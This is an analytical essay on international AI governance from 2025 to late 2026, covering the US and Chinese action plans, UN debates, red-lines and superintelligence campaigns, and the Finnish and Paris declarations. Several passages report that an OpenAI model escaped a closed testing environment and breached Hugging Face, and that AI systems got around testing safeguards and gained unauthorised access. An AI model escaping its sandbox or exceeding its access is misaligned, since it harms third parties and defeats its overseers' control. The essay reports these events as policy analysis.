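The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, almost exactly on the 180-day deadline. Its opening, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. The plan's international section therefore calls for the government to export American chips, models and standards to allies, and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It criticizes many of these bodies for promoting burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct. The plan keeps one part of the earlier safety agenda by calling for the government to test frontier models for national security risks.

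Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China published its own plan. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an international public good and calls for global solidarity to keep it safe, reliable and controllable. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. China's language was much friendlier to international governance than Washington's, but the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action* describes both countries as competing to acquire the best technology and set the rules for it.

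Li's proposal led to the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. More countries signed two weeks later, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia (Fudan University, 2026). Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's convention, so the two agreements' signatories overlap.

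The Next Web calls the founding agreement a treaty, and legally it probably is one, but a treaty can create an organisation without regulating what the organisation discusses. The Chinese ministry's summary lists the aims as promoting cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. It mentions no limits on AI systems, no inspections and no power to make rules for members. China's project therefore looks like a more formal version of the discussion forum that Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018, and very unlike the agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023.

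### The American statement at the UN

Kratsios presented the American position to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, the same week as a public appeal for international red lines on AI. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said, and he also rejected global governance of AI. According to the United Nations transcript, he argued that a better world would come from the freedom of citizens and the sovereignty of nations, not from "bureaucratic management". He described "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation that endangered progress.

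Most other speakers wanted more international action. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that many of them, including South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister, called for formal measures on military AI. China's representative supported a central role for the UN. He also attacked "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American restrictions on technology exports, so China's support for global governance had a commercial side.

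Russia's representative warned that a race for AI could threaten humanity's future, but said the Security Council was the wrong place to deal with it because Western states were overrepresented there. He also dismissed the Bletchley and Paris meetings as unrepresentative. Like the United States, Russia distrusted some international bodies, but it wanted the whole UN membership to decide, while Kratsios wanted no central authority at all.

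The General Assembly was starting a dialogue on AI that week, with further sessions in 2026 and 2027, and the UN planned a 40-member scientific panel to give independent advice. Neither could regulate a company, and no government at the UN was close to creating the kind of control that Kratsios rejected. The U.S. government still objected, and later told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that attempts to control AI through the UN were "counterproductive".

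The US was less opposed to domestic regulation. Kratsios told the G7's technology ministers in December that "complete de-regulation" would not bring the full benefits of AI, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. He wanted lighter rules, made by individual countries.

### The case for the turn

Supporters of the change thought earlier summits had treated a useful technology mainly as a danger. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praised the Paris speech for this reason. R Street argued that layers of restrictive law had discouraged investment in Europe and left it with few leading technology companies. If the United States copied Europe, R Street argued, authoritarian states would fill the gap and spread their views on censorship and privacy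 through their technology. It therefore saw deregulation as a way to protect democratic values as well as profits. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, also praised Vance's speech, calling it a "much-needed paradigm shift".

Regulation is only one explanation for Europe's weakness in technology. Fragmented markets, expensive energy and a shortage of risk capital also matter, and European firms were behind American ones long before the AI Act. The argument that regulation holds companies back is also stronger against broad laws such as the GDPR, which apply to small firms, than against a treaty on frontier AI, because most of the 2023 proposals had thresholds that would have exempted small companies.

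Vance's suspicion of incumbents deserves more credit than his critics gave it. OpenAI's proposed agency would have spared the company's own products. But by 2025 large companies were also asking for less regulation, and those requests warrant the same suspicion. TRT World's *What's Trump’s AI action plan and how it tries to put US* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, praised the American action plan for creating the right regulatory environment "for companies like ours".

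Kratsios's argument about power is harder to answer. He told the Security Council that broad over-regulation encourages centralisation and makes governments more likely to use AI for "tyranny and conquest". A world body strong enough to stop dangerous training runs would hold great power over an important technology, and authoritarian governments would have a say in running it. Supporters of an IAEA-style agency have to explain who would control it. But the argument has little force against the UN's panel and dialogue, which have no such powers.

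The critics' best reply is that being ahead in the race is a sensible defence if advanced AI is dangerous mainly because an enemy might have it, but helps much less if developers might lose control of it. Pressure to stay ahead could even make an accident more likely. Rivalry also does not rule out agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms-control treaties during the Cold War. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who also wanted democracies to lead in AI, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity to deal with the risks.

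### What caused the turn

The change of administration is the clearest cause in the United States. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump repealed it on his first day in office. The same day, he ordered the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and in July 2025 his administration announced it would leave UNESCO again. His government's hostility to global AI governance therefore fits a wider distrust of international bodies. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* adds that the policy reflects scepticism about large-scale risks from AI. This is an inference about motives, but Kratsios's statements support it.

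Trump's election changed the tone of American policy more than its position on binding rules. Under Biden, the United States had helped weaken the Council of Europe's convention before signing it, and had not ratified it. The election ended this cautious participation in treaty-making, but the United States had not supported an inspection agency before then either.

Some commentators gave more weight to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a cheap and capable reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. A week later, after Trump had signed the replacement, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 17 per cent in a day. R Street called this a wake-up call for American policy. The shares fell too late to have prompted either of Trump's orders, and the release came far too late to explain the promise of July 2024. It could have influenced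 Vance's speech and the action plan, which came later.

The general rivalry with China doesn't explain the change of direction, although it began early enough to be a cause. American officials had joined the Council of Europe talks partly to help democracies compete with China, and in 2025 the administration cited the same competition as a reason to avoid international control. Both administrations considered AI important because of the rivalry, but each decided for other reasons whether international rules would help.

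The evidence on lobbying is mixed. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, both major AI investors, endorsed Trump in July 2024 and criticised Biden's AI policy. The promise to repeal Biden's AI order was already in the draft Republican platform by then, though they or others could have pressed for it earlier. The timing makes lobbying a more plausible influence on the action plan. The government asked for public comments in February 2025, and in March OpenAI requested federal rules that would override state laws, citing competition from DeepSeek. The praise from Meta and the Chamber of Commerce came after the decisions, so it shows only that business liked them. Much of the industry also supported a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it on 1 July 2025.

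Governments that expected heavy AI investment had an obvious reason to avoid strict rules that might frighten investors. Vance told the Paris summit that more than half of an estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 would probably go to the United States. But investment can't fully explain the turn to deregulation, because it had been growing quickly since 2023, when the US government introduced reporting rules.

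Europeans were worried about competitiveness before Trump returned to office. In a September 2024 report to the Commission, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, blamed complex regulation, among other things, for holding back European technology firms. In Paris both President Emmanuel Macron and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, as Hallam reports, although Macron also defended regulation as necessary for trust. The Commission had prepared its work programme before Vance spoke, so his speech did not cause it to withdraw the liability law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure caused the change.

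Her denial is plausible for February, but it doesn't establish what caused the delay proposed in November. By then European companies had asked for a pause, the United States had threatened and imposed tariffs, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the AI Act were late. Any of these could have contributed, and the order of events doesn't show which did. Britain's shift also had domestic causes. The government had commissioned a plan to use AI for economic growth in July 2024 and published it a week before Trump took office.

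The alarm of 2023 had also started to fade from official meetings before the American election. The Seoul summit of May 2024 put innovation and inclusion alongside safety, and France then prepared a summit about "action". The new priorities may partly explain this, since leaders who want growth have a reason to talk less about extinction. There was no general loss of concern. Yoshua Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI risks that appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Pew Research Center polls found that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50 per cent in 2025.

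## September 2025 to December 2026: calls for binding limits return

On 22 September 2025, two days before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for binding limits on AI, at the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on outright prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers were the French AI-safety centre CeSIA, the AI-governance non-profit The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

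The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reported more than 200 individual signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The total later passed 300. The former leaders gave the appeal prestige but could no longer commit a government to it. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Several prominent Chinese scientists and the Chinese AI developer Z.ai also signed.

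### Prohibitions instead of an agency

The appeal leaves the red lines for scientists and diplomats to define, but its organisers offer examples of two kinds. Some would ban certain uses of AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance. Others would ban systems with certain behaviours or abilities, such as helping people make weapons of mass destruction, or copying or significantly improving themselves without human authorisation.

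A list of prohibitions begins with obligation and precision, rather than with delegation to an agency as OpenAI's 2023 proposal did, and states can agree to a ban before they agree on who will check it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme while it was a party. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate, which has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The red lines campaign prefers the chemical model. It proposes a treaty, national licensing and a verification body modelled on the IAEA, which mostly postpones the argument over an agency.

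Some of the examples would also be hard to turn into law. One would cover AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them, so somebody would have to measure both rates. The rule on self-improvement could be read as allowing a company to automate as much of its research as it likes if a manager approves. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at all their workshops, but this is weak evidence of agreement between states because the campaign convened the workshops.

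The end-of-2026 deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. The organisers had also set an easier goal for the same date, a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers that would open the way to treaty negotiations. But on 24 September 2026, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), two of the three organisers were still asking governments to start negotiations. By early December, no government had done so.

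Their requests had become more demanding by then. The September 2026 statement asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. The limits would apply until developers could pursue RSI safely, and would use a common threshold that outsiders would verify. The statement pointed out that companies at the time set, measured and judged their own limits.

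### The campaign to ban superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a broader appeal, the 30-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable, and it had strong public support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement did not mention a treaty, but a ban in one country would do little to stop developers in another.

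Red lines would leave most AI development legal. A ban on superintelligence would have to stop developers before they reached it, and nobody knows at what point a model would qualify. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to solve this problem in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would go well beyond OpenAI's proposed agency by capping the computation used for training, tracking AI chips and prohibiting some kinds of research.

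Campaigners kept up the demand in 2026. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in the Time magazine article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* on 23 September that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". By then, a serious incident had made ministers more receptive.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN's new institutions were much more modest. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year, but it covers only non-military AI and may not prescribe policy. The dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies and others exchange views. Both score close to zero on all three scales. They can still give countries without their own AI experts "the same evidence to work from", as Guterres said, quoted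 in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The United States objected even to this. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Days later, at the New Delhi summit, Guterres said the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN India (2026). The red lines campaign had hoped governments would endorse some first prohibitions there, but the summit produced only the declaration, which both the United States and China accepted and which contained no concrete commitments. The United States was therefore consistent in joining a statement that required nothing while opposing a UN body that might one day influence rules.

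In June, according to the UN, the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt. The dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres asked countries to align how they test systems, measure risks and assign responsibility, which they could do without a treaty.

### The UN week of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had escaped a closed testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fifteen American state attorneys general demanded that evidence be preserved, according to *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment "is AI that is too powerful". He asked the countries that host or supply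 AI developers to agree on red lines.

The General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders opened two weeks later. On 21 September the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, Finland and Norway launched a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, attributes the declaration to 22 countries.

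This declaration is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the number is slightly wrong. It had 22 signatories at first, but two were Finland's president and prime minister and a third, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission, so it began with 20 countries. These include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. More leaders joined within days. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had still not signed as of 22 September.

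The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols, including "mandatory" testing before release, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

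The declaration is not binding, and it doesn't specify who would make the testing mandatory. The proposed institution would be weaker than the one OpenAI had described, since it could summon governments to a meeting but apparently couldn't stop a company from deploying a model. Even so, the leaders of 20 countries had endorsed a version of an idea that the UN's advisers had declined to recommend in 2024.

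On Tuesday Guterres used his last address to the leaders as Secretary-General to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The phrase suggests a limit on speed, which none of the declaration's requests mentions, but it has no legal content by itself. Aguirre reports that on the same day Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

On Wednesday the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Sixteen months earlier he had told American senators that a European-style approval system would be disastrous. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The biological weapons ban is close to a red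 line, but the common testing standards could be voluntary.

Kratsios replied that concern about control was no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology, criticised unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models. He did not ask for binding limits either. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global safety standards.

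### Four positions in November

President Macron hosted the next attempt on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text of what the French call the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It lists as signatories nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

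The text is more specific than the September declaration. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to keep the means to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. They also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Most of these provisions are phrased as commitments. However, the Dutch government labels the document a diplomatic statement and it has no ratification clause, so it creates no legal duties. It also sets no shared limits on risk. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this promise has little effect in countries without such standards.

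Ten days later, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The speech made it very unlikely that the United States would join a treaty while Trump was president.

On 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of verifying risks. He did not ask for a treaty, though a framework could become one. He still reserved the words "legally binding" for autonomous weapons, as he had in 2023, and negotiators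 at the weapons talks had failed to agree on binding rules two days before his Barbados speech. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the request.

Britain's plan came a week later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Both the United States and China belong to the G20, which gives the compact an advantage over the September and Paris texts. But G20 declarations are not treaties, so the compact would probably be another voluntary text, and because the G20 works by consensus, either country could weaken it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham also wants international principles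 to come before a British AI law, which would leave companies in Britain with no new legal duties in the meantime.

### Why the calls returned

The breach of Hugging Face in July best explains the timing of the September declaration. The signatories write that they have "recently" seen AI systems get around testing safeguards, exploit vulnerabilities and gain unauthorised access to real-world systems, which closely matches what happened in the breach. Türk's speech and the panel's warning also followed it. The breach was a documented case of a danger that critics of an AI agency could still call hypothetical in 2023, though it was not comparable to Hiroshima in scale.

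The incident can't explain the calls for binding limits that came before it. The red lines appeal and the statement on superintelligence came out in autumn 2025, and the UN panel gave its first warning a month before OpenAI's announcement. In February 2026, France had named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency. The incident therefore more likely persuaded governments to back a demand that campaigners were already making.

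Faster progress fits the longer period better. The red lines campaigners chose 2026 partly because they expected AI's coding skills to speed up AI research, and the September declaration cites warnings that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. But rapid progress doesn't always lead to calls for restraint, and in 2025 it had made the American government more eager to win the AI race. Governments look for limits when they fear the technology more than their rivals, and otherwise look for an advantage.

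Company leaders' warnings also had a visible effect. A week before Altman and Amodei spoke, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that such warnings demanded urgent international legal work, and Miliband told the Security Council that governments could not ignore the companies "because they are right". Yet the heads of the same companies had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and governments responded then with voluntary declarations. The warnings probably carried more weight in 2026 because one of the companies had just lost control of a system. The companies also have a commercial reason to want common standards, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, but this doesn't make the warnings false.

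### The objections to a treaty

American refusal is the most serious obstacle. Transformer predicted in September 2025 that it would keep the red lines appeal from achieving much, and so far that has been right. The campaign replies that middle powers have concluded treaties without the largest military powers before, and cites the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because a country can clear its own fields of landmines whatever the United States does, but banning dangerous training runs at home would still leave it exposed to a model trained in California. The ban would also restrain few frontier developers, because few are based in the states that signed the September declaration.

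These states could still use access to their customers as leverage. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that don't meet basic safety requirements, roughly as the EU's AI Act already does, and a treaty could make such exclusions uniform across the EU, Canada, Australia and others. The treaty would give the coalition some influence over American companies without American consent, but it would risk retaliation, since Vance had said in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign rules on its technology firms. It would also do little about a system that a company used only internally.

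Internal use also makes verification harder. Inspectors could plausibly watch a few very large training runs, as Brundage argued, but recursive self-improvement may look from outside like ordinary computing in a data centre that also serves customers. Campaigners propose letting auditors enter the companies, choose their own tests and publish their findings. This could work where a government enforces it. But a government that wanted its own companies to win could obstruct the auditors, and other states might not find out in time, as happened with Soviet biological weapons.

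The remaining objection is that limits would help rivals. This is a strong argument against one country stopping alone or a treaty that only cautious states join, but a much weaker one against a treaty that covers both the United States and China, because each would give up the race only if the other did. Neither has offered to do so. China now speaks more favorably about the UN but has not proposed limits on its own developers, and the open-source models it promotes are the hardest kind to control after release. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the need for guardrails at a summit in 2026, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and the two countries had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. A narrow prohibition of that sort is the most likely starting point, partly because neither country would have to slow down its AI companies to comply.
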